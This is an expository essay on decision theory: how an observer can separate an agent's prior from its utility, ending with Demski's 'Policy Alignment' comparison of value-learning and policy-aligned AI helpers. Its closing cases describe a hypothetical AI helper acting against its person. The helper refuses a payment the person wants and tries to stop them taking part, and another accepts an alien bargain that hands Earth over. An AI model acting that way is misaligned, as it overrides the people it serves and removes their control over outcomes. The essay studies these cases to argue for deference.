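In *Policy Alignment*, Demski uses rotation to argue that it makes no difference whether we say an agent gives an event a very low probability or cares very little about what happens if it occurs. He imagines an agent that wants as much love as possible and can't assign any utility to a universe where love isn't real. It may seem to ignore evidence that love isn't real. According to Demski, we can say either that it doesn't care what happens in such a universe or that it considers such a universe extremely unlikely.

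Rescaling by state supports this claim if the observer only knows how the agent ranks its acts, the acts don't affect whether love is real, and utility may depend on the state. Suppose the agent gives loveless worlds a probability of 1/2, and its choices change utility by only 0.02 there. Those worlds then count as much in comparing acts as worlds with a probability of 0.01 where its choices change utility by 1. If its choices make no difference in loveless worlds, the observer can't infer the probability of those worlds from the ranking.

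Rotation supports the claim only in special cases, and the result isn't quite what Demski describes. Rotation makes an event very unlikely by bringing *c*V + *d* close to zero, which is possible only if the event is near the top or bottom of the agent's ranking. Loveless worlds are at the bottom for Demski's agent, so we can lower their probability as far as we like. In the following example, their probability falls from 1/2 to 1/100, and we choose the units of utility so that the two worlds with love keep their old values.

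| World | Probability before | Utility before | Probability after | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No love | 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 | −131 |
| Some love | 0.25 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Much love | 0.25 | 2 | 0.66 | 2 |

The new agent considers a loveless world very unlikely and disastrous. It has to, because the old agent regarded even a small increase in the chance of a loveless world as bad news, and rotation preserves that preference. An agent that thought such a world unlikely but only slightly worse than a world with some love would rank events differently, so an observer who knew the whole ranking could tell the two agents apart.

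If loveless worlds are in the middle of the ranking, rotation may not help. For example, there might also be worlds full of hatred, as bad as the loving worlds are good and just as likely, with a loveless world exactly halfway between. A loveless world is then as good as the certain event, so its probability stays the same in every rotation, however little the agent cares about what happens there. Rotation also can't make the agent start caring about differences within an event, because equally good events stay equally good.

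Demski later made the stronger claim that neither choices nor "verbally claimed preferences" could distinguish small probability from small concern. This is too strong if the agent can tell us which of any two events it would rather learn was true. His conclusion holds for an observer who sees only ordinary choices between acts, but because of state-dependent utility, not rotation.

### Do the strange correlations matter?

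A commenter on Demski's path example didn't understand why an agent would assign probabilities to its own acts while deciding between them, or how its choice of path could become correlated with a hidden fact about the world. Demski agreed that the correlation was "definitely weird" and said he had not expected it before working out the example. He considers it a counterintuitive consequence of the axioms. Savage's axioms exclude it, but Demski considers this cheating.

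He also said that the probabilities of the acts could be anything without changing the decision. This is true if the probability of each world given each act stays the same, since the value of going left depends only on what happens if the agent goes left. But the probabilities of the acts can change the ranking as a whole. If the agent were 90% sure it would go left, whichever world it was in, the left-hand world would be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 instead of 0. The agent would be glad to learn that it was in that world because it would expect to take the path to the city.

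Another commenter pointed out that an agent who considers the worlds equally likely and its act independent of them must give the city and the swamp the same probability. The original probabilities of the two are equal, but every rotation makes them unequal. If the observer knew that the agent believed in this independence, he could reject every rotated description. But he can't infer this belief from the ranking, because the ranking fits the correlated probabilities equally well.

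The rotated pair can mispredict the choices of an agent that follows causal decision theory, even though it ranks every event correctly. Such an agent doesn't treat its choice of path as evidence about which world it is in, so it weights the outcome in each world by that world's unconditional probability. Suppose the right path leads to an inn worth 0.3 in both worlds. Going left is worth 0.25, so the agent goes right. After a 30-degree rotation, the inn is worth 1.06 and the left-hand world has a probability of about 0.37. An evidential agent still goes right, because the expected utility of going left, conditional on doing so, is only 0.97. But a causal agent with the rotated pair would value going left at 0.37 × 3.73 + 0.63 × 0.06, or about 1.42, and would go left instead.

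Broome answers a similar difficulty by treating Jeffrey's theory as a theory of value, not of decision. He describes two self-interested people who think alike and are playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by acting nastily whatever the other does, so Broome accepts the usual view that both should act nastily. But each would be pleased to learn that she was going to act nicely, because the other would then probably do the same. The theory ranks events by how welcome such news would be, and an agent can have this ranking without choosing by it.

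According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi has argued that probabilities for one's own acts have no sensible interpretation, while Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz have replied that they are meaningful and that deliberation often needs them. If an agent has made up its mind and gives the options it rejected probability zero, the ordinary formula for conditional expected utility is undefined for those options, so the agent can't tell which of them was better. Joyce's *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* avoids this problem by using conditional probabilities that remain defined even when the condition has probability zero.

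### Asking what the agent thinks is likelier

Joyce solves the problem of multiple priors by not trying to get all of an agent's beliefs from its preferences. He adds a second ranking, which orders any two events by how likely the agent thinks they are, with ties allowed. This ranking has to satisfy its own axioms. For example, if A is likelier than B, and C is incompatible with both, then "A or C" must be likelier than "B or C". The ranking must also fit the agent's preferences, so if it puts A below B, the preferences can't imply the opposite. Joyce proves that if both rankings satisfy the axioms, only one probability distribution fits them, and the utility function is unique except for its zero and unit.

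In the path example, one judgement is enough. If the agent considers the city and the swamp equally likely, *c* must be 0, which leaves only the original pair in the family of rotations. In larger problems, it is also enough for the observer to know the exact probability of one event that isn't as good as the certain event, because *c* is the only unknown. Rescaling by state has many more free numbers, so one judgement wouldn't fix them all.

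Joyce argues that a rational agent can have beliefs that its preferences don't reveal. Otherwise, a person with mild preferences could have no opinion about whether some very good event was likelier than some very bad one, but might acquire an opinion just by caring more, which he finds absurd. Even a Buddhist who had extinguished all desire could still think that some events were unlikely.

This is a convincing reason to treat an epistemic prior as more than just one half of a description of the agent's preferences. It helps less with a fixed prior. From an updateless agent's judgements of likelihood, we can infer what it currently believes, but not the weights it uses to rank its policies. If those weights are a caring measure, the agent may have no further belief that could show which rotated pair was correct.

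### Is Savage's unique prior worth having?

An observer could avoid rotation by using Savage's framework, but Joyce thinks its unique prior comes from "mostly smoke and mirrors". To compare the probabilities of any two events, the theory needs acts whose outcomes are equally good in both. No plausible act would make the destruction of all life by an asteroid as good as a thousand years of peace and prosperity. Richard Bradley has obtained a unique prior in an extension of Jeffrey's theory that includes conditional prospects, such as "if it rains, we stay in". Joyce objects that one of Bradley's versions also needs an implausible assumption, that for any two events X and Y, some Z makes "Y and Z" exactly as good as X.

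*Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli, 2020) discusses a 2017 book in which Bradley uses Jeffrey's theory to examine whether expected utility theories require too much of a rational agent. Samet and Schmeidler's 2019 theorem about agents who rank events connects Jeffrey's framework with Savage's. If we fix an act in Savage's model, each state becomes a complete description of what happens, and the agent can rank sets of states much as Jeffrey's agent ranks events. Samet and Schmeidler also find that several prior-utility pairs can represent the ranking.

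Some recent defenders of Jeffrey's theory argue that it is better suited than Savage's to an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. They say it lets the agent have beliefs about what it will do and doesn't require the agent to rank acts it considers impossible, such as one that causes a nuclear war if it rains. One critic answered that Savage's framework can also describe such an agent if we interpret "states" and "acts" more broadly than as states of the world and physical acts.

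Jeffrey's theory also has a demanding requirement: the agent must compare every pair of events, including many it could never choose between. Demski admits that this "might be a little absurd". The farmer can show by his choice whether he prefers planting or building a levee, but he can't choose between a flood and a dry year. Unless the observer can learn such preferences another way, he knows only how the farmer ranks acts, and the larger freedom to rescale by state remains.

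## What further evidence could separate the prior from the utility?

To separate the farmer's prior from his utility, an observer who has seen his choices between planting and building a levee still needs to know the ratio of the levee's advantage in a flood to planting's advantage in a dry year. The ratio is 2 if the farmer gives a flood a probability of 1/2, and 8 if he gives it 1/5.

Savage fixes the ratio by assuming that some prize is worth the same in every state. Economists have since found ways to measure the ratio, but each requires its own assumption.

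### Asking about stated probabilities

The observer could ask the farmer what he would do if the chance of a flood were some stated number. Dreze and Rustichini suggest using such hypothetical preferences when the agent can't influence the state. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, give the example of a football fan who can watch a game in an open stadium or at home on television. Before he hears the forecast, he may know that he will stay at home unless the chance of rain is below 10%.

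With the farmer, the observer can start from an ordinary choice. Suppose the farmer is indifferent between planting and building a levee that has only a 1/2 chance of holding. Then the probability of a flood times the advantage of a sound levee must be twice the probability of a dry year times the advantage of planting. This holds under both pairs. The observer now asks how likely a flood would have to be for planting and a sound levee to be equally good:

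| Farmer's answer | Levee's advantage divided by planting's | His odds of a flood | His probability of a flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 | 2/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/9 | 8 | 2/8 | 1/5 |

If the answer is 1/3, a dry year is twice as likely as a flood at the point of indifference, so the levee's advantage in a flood must be twice its disadvantage in a dry year. Dividing the 2 from the ordinary choice by this ratio gives the farmer's own odds.

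The calculation assumes that the farmer reasons with the stated number. Suppose his own probability of a flood is 1/2, and he unconsciously averages it with the stated number. He will then report indifference at 1/6, since the average of 1/6 and 1/2 is 1/3. The observer will conclude that the levee's advantage is five times as large and that the farmer's probability of a flood is 2/7.

*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) requires an agent's actual preferences to be consistent with its preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution. Baccelli cites a proof that preferences under one such distribution don't uniquely determine the agent's beliefs. The observer could rescale the utilities behind those preferences too, by supposing that the agent used probabilities other than the stated ones.

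In Karni and Schmeidler's theory, the agent therefore also compares lotteries with different stated probabilities. For instance, the fan has to say whether he would rather be in the stadium in the rain or at home in sunshine. Their consistency axiom requires his hypothetical and actual preferences to agree about what is better within each state. The economist Tsakas says the 1990 theorem of Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane uses similar evidence, since their agent compares lotteries in different states.

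Baccelli is right that many of the comparisons can't be made as choices. Nobody can choose between rain and sunshine. Mr. Smith can't choose between an operation that has certainly succeeded and one that has certainly failed, so the observer has to take his word for which he prefers. Karni and Schmeidler argue, however, that people do sometimes choose between different probabilities, for example when they cancel a flight in bad weather and travel by land.

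An earlier theory by Peter Fishburn lets the agent compare acts conditional on different events. It requires that, for any two events that can't both happen, some outcome in each is no better than some outcome in the other. Karni and Schmeidler object that this requirement doesn't fit life insurance, where a person may prefer every outcome in which he lives to every outcome in which he dies. Their own theory doesn't have this requirement.

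Their theory can also distinguish two versions of Mr. Smith who both ignore bets on his wife's death. One is certain that she will live, but would still rather have $100 than nothing if she died. The other wouldn't care about money at all if she died. The theory assigns her death a probability of zero in the first case, but can't determine its probability in the second. A later note, *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), states that, in general, the probability is unique only conditional on the states in which the agent prefers some prizes to others.

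### Letting the agent change the odds

An agent that can influence the state can reveal the missing ratio through choices it could actually make. The economist Drèze, who first used this approach in a 1958 dissertation, gives the example of a sailor about to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm is building. He may meet no storm, one that does minor damage, or one that brings down his mast. He can sail alone or take a volunteer crew, which would make losing the mast less likely.

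Suppose the observer offers the sailor a bonus of $100 after minor damage and $50 after losing the mast, and this bonus is worth the same to him with or without the crew. The crew makes minor damage more likely and losing the mast less likely, so the bonus can be worth the same only if he values $100 after minor damage as much as $50 after losing the mast. If, when sailing alone, he is also indifferent between being offered only the $100 and only the $50, he must think the two kinds of damage are equally likely without the crew.

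Drèze compares two lotteries to test whether the bonus has the same value to the sailor when he sails alone as when he sails with the crew. The first gives him equal chances of sailing alone with the bonus and sailing with the crew without it. In the second, the bonus comes with the crewed voyage instead. The sailor is indifferent between the lotteries exactly when the bonus adds the same value to both voyages.

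The crew doesn't affect whether there is a storm, so this comparison can't relate the value of money after a calm crossing to its value after a storm. Drèze therefore adds tomorrow's weather forecast, which changes the sailor's probability of a storm. In general, the acts and forecasts must produce as many linearly independent lists of state probabilities as there are states (no list can be a weighted sum of the others). Drèze accepts that many situations, perhaps most, won't meet this condition.

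The method also assumes that the crew doesn't change what the bonus is worth in each state. If the sailor would feel obliged to share his winnings with them, the observer will misread his choices. Baccelli describes this dependence of utility on acts as a second reason, besides its dependence on states, that the same preferences can fit many prior-utility pairs. Drèze drops the assumption that utility doesn't depend on the state, and assumes instead that, within each state, it doesn't depend on the act. The new assumption is often easier to believe, but choices can't prove it.

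### Using evidence whose probability the agent knows

The farmer's two possible priors imply different probabilities for the signal, so knowing how likely he thinks the signal is can separate them, even though watching him respond to it didn't. Suppose the signal has a probability of 0.6 in a dry year and 0.2 in a flood. A farmer who gives a dry year 0.5 expects the signal with probability 0.4, and one who gives it 0.8 expects it with probability 0.52. If the farmer accepts an official figure of 0.4 for the signal, only the first prior fits. Drèze uses the forecast in the same way, taking the probabilities of the forecasts from the weather office.

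In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2023) uses this idea to measure beliefs about events the agent can't influence. In the paper's example, a man with a serious neurological condition will either recover within a year or remain paralysed. His wife is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he remains paralysed. If a dollar were worth the same to her either way, her probability of recovery would have to be 0.9, because she would be risking $10,000 to gain $90,000. But she values money more if he recovers and they can spend it together.

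The observer therefore asks her about something else, which Tsakas calls a proxy. Here the proxy is whether her husband gets an experimental drug or a placebo in a clinical trial, each with a 50% chance. Bets that pay only if he recovers can show how likely she thinks it is that he got the drug, given that he recovers. If she doesn't care which treatment he had once she knows whether he recovered, money has the same value to her in all the cases where such a bet could pay. Bets that pay only if he remains paralysed work the same way.

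Suppose her answers are 0.8 if he recovers and 0.4 if he remains paralysed. If *x* is her probability that he recovers in the trial, then

0.8*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*) = 0.5

and *x* is 0.25. This determines the probability of every combination:

| | Recovers | Remains paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The 0.25 partly reflects the effect she expects from the drug. Without the trial, she would put his chance of recovery at her probability of recovery given the placebo, which is 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. The insurance choice then implies that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't. An observer who assumed that a dollar was worth the same to her in both cases would have wrongly concluded that she was optimistic about his recovery.

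The method depends on four conditions. She must not care about the treatment for its own sake, as she might if the drug had side effects. The placebo must not change her opinion of his chances. She must accept the 50% figure, and she must think that the drug affects recovery. Choices can sometimes refute one of the first three conditions, but they can never confirm it. Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers replace an implausible assumption about the variable they care about with a more plausible one about another variable.

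Observers can also choose among proxies. The wife might hear that a doctor who is equally likely to be an expert or a charlatan has predicted recovery. Or recovery might be linked to a gene that half of all men carry.

However, a proxy also needs to be strongly connected to the event. If the drug barely helped and her answers were 0.52 and 0.49, *x* would be 1/3, but changing the second answer to 0.50 would reduce *x* to zero. Few people can report their probabilities to within one percentage point, so a proxy that satisfies all four conditions can still be useless.

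### Watching how often choices change

*Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) shows how to separate the prior from the utility when nobody can announce a credible probability for the evidence. The observer looks at how often the agent makes each choice under two information treatments, one strictly more informative than the other. One treatment is enough if the observer already knows how the signals work.

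A simple case shows why frequencies help. In one treatment the farmer gets no signal, and in the other he gets one of two signals. His choices show that his odds of a dry year triple in 40% of cases and halve in the other 60%. Only one of his two possible priors equals the average of the probabilities after the signal, as the reflection principle requires:

| Probability of a dry year before the signal | After the favourable signal | After the unfavourable signal | Average |
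|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

This calculation assumes that the signals come as often as the farmer's prior implies. The real weather determines how often each signal comes, so if he is wrong about the climate, the calculation gives the true frequency of dry years instead of his prior.

An earlier version of Lu's theory requires the agent to be Bayesian and the signals to change its beliefs but not its tastes (talk announcement, *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities*, UCI School of Social Sciences, 2016). Tsakas finds the method very promising but notes that it may need a lot of data, because the observer has to estimate how often each choice occurs.

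Knowing the agent's information costs is not enough to separate its prior from its utility. In *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2022) study an agent that chooses what to learn before acting. They prove that information costs place no testable restrictions on the agent's choices unless one also restricts how the value of each act depends on the state. They also find that an agent's choices from one menu often determine what it would choose from every smaller menu, so in such cases an observer may be able to predict the agent well without knowing its utilities.

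### Paying people to state their beliefs

Researchers could also ask the wife how likely her husband is to recover. To encourage an honest and careful answer, they often use a scoring rule, which pays more for a more accurate report. One rule pays 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and 1 − *r*² if it doesn't, where *r* is the reported probability. If money is worth the same to someone whether or not the event happens, and their true probability is *p*, they do best in expectation by reporting *r* = *p*.

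If a dollar is worth *k* times as much to her when the event happens, her best report is instead

*r* = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

For the wife, *p* is 0.1 and *k* is 81, so she does best by reporting 0.9, the same wrong figure that the observer got from her insurance choice. Some scoring rules pay in chances of winning a prize, which removes the effect of her attitude to risk, but she still values the prize more if her husband recovers. Tsakas notes that almost all methods in the belief-elicitation literature recover the probability she would have if money were equally valuable in every state.

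Karni, and later Jaffray and Karni, proposed increasing the payments so that the agent's stake in the event matters less and less. This assumes a limit to how much the state itself can matter to the agent. Tsakas points out that the payments must be either enormous or hypothetical. Jaffray and Karni's other method is for someone who already stands to gain or lose money on the event. It measures the hidden stake first and then the belief, but it doesn't help with the wife, whose stake isn't financial.

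The observer could also ask her without offering payment. She then has no financial reason to distort her answer, but she may have other reasons. Mr. Smith, for example, might overstate his wife's chances in order to comfort her. Baccelli says economists prefer to infer beliefs from preferences partly because this is meant to identify the beliefs a person is ready to act on.

### Must the evidence go beyond choices?

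Baccelli argues that when the agent cannot influence the events, no complete solution can rely on choices alone. One reason is that Mr. Smith's bets on the operation can fit a survival probability of either 1/2 or 2/3. Baccelli also gives a harder case, in which *x* dollars are worth *x*, −*x*, √*x* or −√*x*, depending on which of four events occurs. The agent's attitudes to money differ so much between these events that comparing bets across them may never yield a probability. He concludes that a complete solution must also use preferences that no choice could express, as Karni and Schmeidler do.

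Drèze's sailor is consistent with Baccelli's claim when he decides whether to take a crew, because he influences what happens to his mast. The forecast challenges the claim more, as do Tsakas's proxy and Lu's two treatments, which both appeared after Baccelli made it. In all three, the agent can be powerless over the event and the data can consist entirely of choices. A clinical trial of a new surgical technique could reveal that Mr. Smith gives his wife a 1/2 chance of surviving without it, even if he would enjoy everything half as much after her death. Baccelli's claim therefore overstates what data the observer needs in such cases.

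It is more convincing as a claim about assumptions. Mr. Smith's choices can't prove that he believes the announced probabilities or that he doesn't care about the technique itself. Tsakas accepts this, and says the advantage of a proxy is that the observer can pick one for which these assumptions are reasonable.

If "complete" means that nothing would matter to Mr. Smith after his wife's death, a bet that pays only if she dies gives him no reason to answer carefully. A proxy can then set only an upper limit. Suppose the paralysed man's wife likewise wouldn't care about money if he stayed paralysed. Her answer of 0.8 would show only that her probability of recovery in the trial is at most 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, because he can't be more likely to take the drug and recover than to take it. Karni and Schmeidler's hypothetical preferences can't settle such cases either, so the observer has to ask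 the person directly what they believe.

### What if the agent makes mistakes?

The remedies so far assume that the agent's choices maximize expected utility. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong ask what an observer can learn without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function, which assigns a value to each act in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and errors, so a mistaken prior would be part of it.

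Even an observer who knows the person's whole policy can't work out the reward function, because for every reward function there is some planner that produces the policy. These three splits fit anyone:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Produces this policy whatever the reward function is | 0 for everything |
| Always takes the act with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the person does, 0 for anything else |
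| Always takes the act with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the person does, 0 for anything else |

Preferring the simplest split does little to separate the three in the table, because all three are about as simple as possible. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any split has to contain enough information to generate the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. Each split in the table adds only a few instructions to a description of the policy.

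The split we would find reasonable is probably more complicated, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have to include the size of each such effect. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and one person may change their mind. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the reasonable split is more complicated but don't prove it, since they have no formal definition of "reasonable".

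Their other result doesn't depend on that argument. Reversing the reward function in the reasonable split, and having the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward function it receives, leaves the policy unchanged and the description hardly any longer. A farmer who builds a levee because he wants to protect his land behaves exactly like one who wants it flooded and always picks the worst means to his end. The observer could tell that a rational farmer preferred having a levee in a flood, but without assuming rationality, even that preference is uncertain.

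Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which a single character encoded the reasonable split. The results therefore apply only to languages that can express simple operations, such as reversing a reward function, in a few instructions. Ordinary programming languages can do this, so the restriction is mild.

People often agree about what others want and when they are making a mistake. From this, Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people share assumptions about reward functions and rationality that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and don't come from observation. They call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for the smallest set that would let an observer infer the rest from data.

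A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they are more likely to choose better options but sometimes make random mistakes. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β*v*), where *v* is its expected utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses better options. If building the levee is worth 1, planting is worth 0.5, and β is 2, the farmer builds the levee about 73% of the time. Both of his prior-utility pairs give the same 73%, so allowing for random mistakes doesn't separate them. It also gives the observer a third unknown, β, to estimate.

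Real mistakes are often systematic. Mindermann and Armstrong cite 2015 work by Owain Evans and colleagues that inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead or discounting the future hyperbolically (so that a short delay matters much more when it starts now). Other researchers have inferred how far ahead players of simple economic games plan and how impulsive they are.

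Suppose eating a cake gives someone a pleasure of 6 at once and a harm of 10 a day later, and he discounts each by dividing it by one plus the delay in days. At the bakery, the cake is worth 6 − 10/2 = 1, so he eats it. The day before, it is worth 6/2 − 10/3, or about −0.33, so he plans a route that avoids the bakery. An observer who saw him only at the counter might conclude that the cake was good for him on balance. After seeing both choices, the observer could infer that he was impatient and that the harm was larger than the pleasure.

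This works only because the observer has assumed a particular form of bias and the same pleasure and harm in both choices. He has also assumed that the impatience is a mistake. Someone else could say that the person's real preferences are the ones he has at the counter, and that he was wrong to avoid the bakery. More observations of the person's behaviour won't settle that disagreement.

### Which prior do these methods recover?

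Even when a method works, the probability it recovers may not be the prior the observer wants:

| Method | Probability it recovers |
|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | The belief behind the agent's actual choices |
| Acts that change the odds | The agent's probability of each state given each act |
| Proxy | The belief the agent would hold without the proxy |
| Two information treatments | The belief before the signals in the study |
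| Scoring rule | The agent's current belief, if it has no stake in the event |

For an updating agent, these probabilities guide its choices at the time. An updateless agent can have the same current beliefs but act on weights that those beliefs don't reveal. Suppose such an agent has seen the coin land tails and is willing to pay Omega $100. It refuses an ordinary bet on heads, because accepting would only lose money on tails. Under a scoring rule, it also reports a probability of zero for heads. Using a proxy doesn't help either, since bets that pay only on heads can no longer pay anything.

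Lu's method comes closest to finding the agent's fixed prior, because it recovers a belief from before the signals. An observer who began before the toss might find the weight of 1/2 on heads. But the agent's fixed prior may be much older than the study. If the agent ruled out Lizard World years ago, its belief at the start of the study gives Lizard World no weight, but its fixed prior may still give it some.

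To find those weights, the observer needs choices that affect what happens in other branches, as in counterfactual mugging. Even if he varies the prize on heads, he still needs one more number to separate the weights from the value of a dollar in each branch. An agent that pays only for a prize above $300 may give heads a weight of 1/4 and value a dollar equally in both branches, or it may give heads a weight of 1/2 and value a dollar on heads a third as much as a dollar on tails.

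The observer could in principle separate these two descriptions by asking which policy the agent would choose if its prior gave heads and tails equal weight. If it would then pay for any prize above $100, it values a dollar equally in both branches, and its actual weight on heads is 1/4. If it would still require more than $300, its actual weight on heads is 1/2.

This works only if the agent puts the stated weights into its prior. Telling it after the toss that the coin was fair just gives it another observation, which doesn't change its fixed weights. If the weights are a caring measure, the agent might reasonably reply that it can't distinguish caring more about the heads branch from valuing a dollar more there.

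## Whose prior should an agent use when it acts for another?

An observer who can't separate the farmer's prior from his utility function may still want to help him. Abram Demski's 2018 essay *Policy Alignment* proposes a rule for helpers that doesn't need the separation. The essay came out of a conversation in which Demski claimed that an AI could learn someone's utility function, try to maximize it, and still not be perfectly aligned with that person, and Stuart Armstrong challenged him to give specific examples.

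Demski argues against a helper keeping what a person wants but replacing her poorly informed beliefs with better ones. The idea is tempting because most people expect a helper to look past mistakes. If someone driving to the market takes a wrong turning, a good helper puts her back on the road to the market and doesn't conclude that she likes the wrong road.

### Two rules for a helper

Suppose a helper sees evidence *e* and then takes one of several actions. Let *p* and *u* be the person's prior and utility function, let *r* be the helper's own prior, and let "*a* after *e*" be the event that the helper takes action *a* if it sees *e*.

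In value learning, the helper infers the person's utility function and maximizes it by the helper's own probabilities. It chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ *r*(*w* | *a* after *e*) × *u*(*w*)

In policy alignment, the helper does what the person would prefer by the person's own probabilities and utilities. It chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ *p*(*w* | *a* after *e*) × *u*(*w*)

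Both sums run over possible worlds and differ only in that *p* replaces *r*. Demski assumes the person is perfectly rational. If the person thinks causally, the helper should replace the conditional probability with the person's beliefs about what the helper's action would cause.

Neither formula conditions on *e* itself, because the person judges "*a* after *e*" as part of a policy, without having seen the evidence, as an updateless agent would. This gives the same answer as updating the person's prior on *e*, unless the action also affects worlds in which the helper doesn't see *e*. A policy-aligned helper can therefore respond to evidence that the person will never see.

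Demski compares a policy-aligned helper to an updateless agent. The helper avoids conflict with a person by choosing from that person's perspective, just as the updateless agent avoids conflict with its later self by choosing from its earlier self's perspective.

### Does it matter which pair the helper finds?

Under policy alignment, the helper scores each action *a* by the value that the person gives to the event "*a* after *e*". Any two prior-utility pairs that represent the same preferences rank these events in the same order, so the helper chooses the same action whichever pair it uses.

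This proof covers Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, which keeps the order of all events. It also covers rescaling by state if the helper's action doesn't affect the state, because rescaling then divides every action's score by the same number.

The proof fails for value learning. Suppose the helper has found a rescaled pair, in which someone has divided the utilities in each state by *g*(*s*) and multiplied the prior by *g*(*s*). The value learner throws the prior away and keeps the utilities, so *g* no longer cancels. When it compares planting with building a levee, the difference between the two scores is

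*r*(dry) × (planting's advantage when dry) / *g*(dry) − *r*(flood) × (levee's advantage in a flood) / *g*(flood)

The helper plants if *g*(dry) is small enough and builds the levee if *g*(flood) is small enough. Both versions of *g* fit the farmer's choices perfectly. A value learner can therefore take either action, as long as it gives both states some probability and each action is better in one of them.

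Rotation can mislead a value learner too. The woman with the lottery ticket might value money in proportion to the amount and give the ticket a 1/2 chance of paying $3, or she might value *m* dollars at *m*/(1 + *m*) and give it a 4/5 chance. Under either description, she keeps the ticket rather than sell it for $1. Suppose a value learner believes the chance is 1/2 but infers the second description of her. Using that description's utility function with its own probability, it values keeping the ticket at 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and selling it at 0.5, so it sells. If the first description was the true one, the learner has acted against her wishes even though they agree about the odds.

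Policy alignment is immune to such errors only if the pairs agree about the helper's options, which may include things the person could never do. Suppose the farmer's helper can divert the river, which guarantees a dry year, and then plant. The alternative is a levee with an 80% chance of holding. The levee is worth 0.8 under both of the farmer's pairs, but diverting the river and planting is worth 1 under the first and only 0.625 under the second. Both pairs fit everything the farmer did when he had no power over the river, yet diverting it is the better choice under the first pair and the levee is better under the second. Demski's claim still holds because he compares pairs that agree about every event, including the event that the helper diverts the river. But to rely on that agreement, the helper needs to know much more about the farmer's preferences than his past choices show.

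### Helping the farmer

Under the farmer's first pair, a dry year and a flood each have a probability of 1/2, planting in a dry year is worth 1, and a levee in a flood is worth 2. Under his second pair, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the values are 0.625 and 5. He builds the levee under either pair. His helper gives a dry year a probability of 0.75.

If a value learner uses the first pair, planting is worth 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 and the levee 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so it plants. If it uses the second pair, planting is worth 0.75 × 0.625, or about 0.47, and the levee 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, so it builds the levee.

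What the farmer wants depends on where the helper's 0.75 came from. If it is the helper's own prior, the farmer has no reason to change his mind, and he wants the levee. But if the helper also started at 1/2 and then saw the signal that is three times as likely in a dry year, and the farmer would read that signal in the same way, he wants the helper to plant.

| Source of the helper's 0.75 | What the farmer wants | Value learner with first pair | Value learner with second pair |
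|---|---|---|---|
| The helper's own prior | Levee | Plants | Builds levee |
| The signal | Planting | Plants | Builds levee |

The value learner's decision depends only on its final probability and the utilities it has found, so it does the same thing in both rows. The farmer wants different things in the two rows, so the value learner goes against his wishes in one of them whichever pair it uses.

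A policy-aligned helper has to know how much of its confidence comes from evidence. Under both pairs, the product of probability and utility is 0.5 for planting in a dry year and 1 for building a levee in a flood, so the farmer prefers planting once the evidence is more than twice as likely in a dry year as in a flood. A helper could also reach a 0.75 probability of a dry year by starting at 0.6 and seeing evidence exactly twice as likely in a dry year, but that evidence would leave the farmer indifferent.

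The helper has to use the farmer's own estimate of how strong the evidence is. If the helper sees a pattern in satellite data that the farmer considers meaningless, the farmer still wants the levee.

The farmer doesn't always do better with a policy-aligned helper. Suppose the first pair describes him correctly and floods really come in one year out of four. A value learner with that pair will plant against his wishes, and on average he will get more of what he values. If floods come every other year, the same helper will leave him much worse off. Demski intends the cases to show why a helper should defer to the person even when it is confident that it knows better.

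### Three cases against value learning

In all three cases, the value learner knows the person's utility function with certainty and is updateless with respect to its own prior. So its behaviour can't be the result of a mistake about the person's values, or of the familiar problems of agents that update.

Suppose Omega offers a counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Omega asks for $100 if the 500,000th digit is even, and would have paid $10,000 if it were odd. The helper has the first million digits in its memory from the start, while the person knows at most a hundred. By the person's prior, a policy of paying is worth $4,950. The helper's prior already includes the fact that the digit is even, so by that prior the policy is worth −$100. The helper therefore refuses to pay, although the person would want it to. If Omega approaches the person instead, the helper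 may try to stop them from taking part.

**A prior that is too broad.** The first case might only show that a helper's prior shouldn't include knowledge the person lacks. Demski therefore considers a helper with no specific knowledge of our world, whose prior is the universal distribution. This prior may give some strange universe more weight than ours. Its inhabitants could offer to serve the person's values there if the helper serves alien values in most other universes, including ours. Suppose their universe has weight 0.002 and ours 0.001, and a universe is worth 1 if it serves the person's values and 0 if it doesn't. Counting only these two, accepting is worth 0.002 and refusing 0.001, so the helper accepts and gives Earth to the aliens. The person would refuse if their own prior gave our universe more weight than the aliens' universe. Demski doesn't think this exact bargain is likely,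 but he finds it plausible that a universe with more weight than ours would offer something similar.

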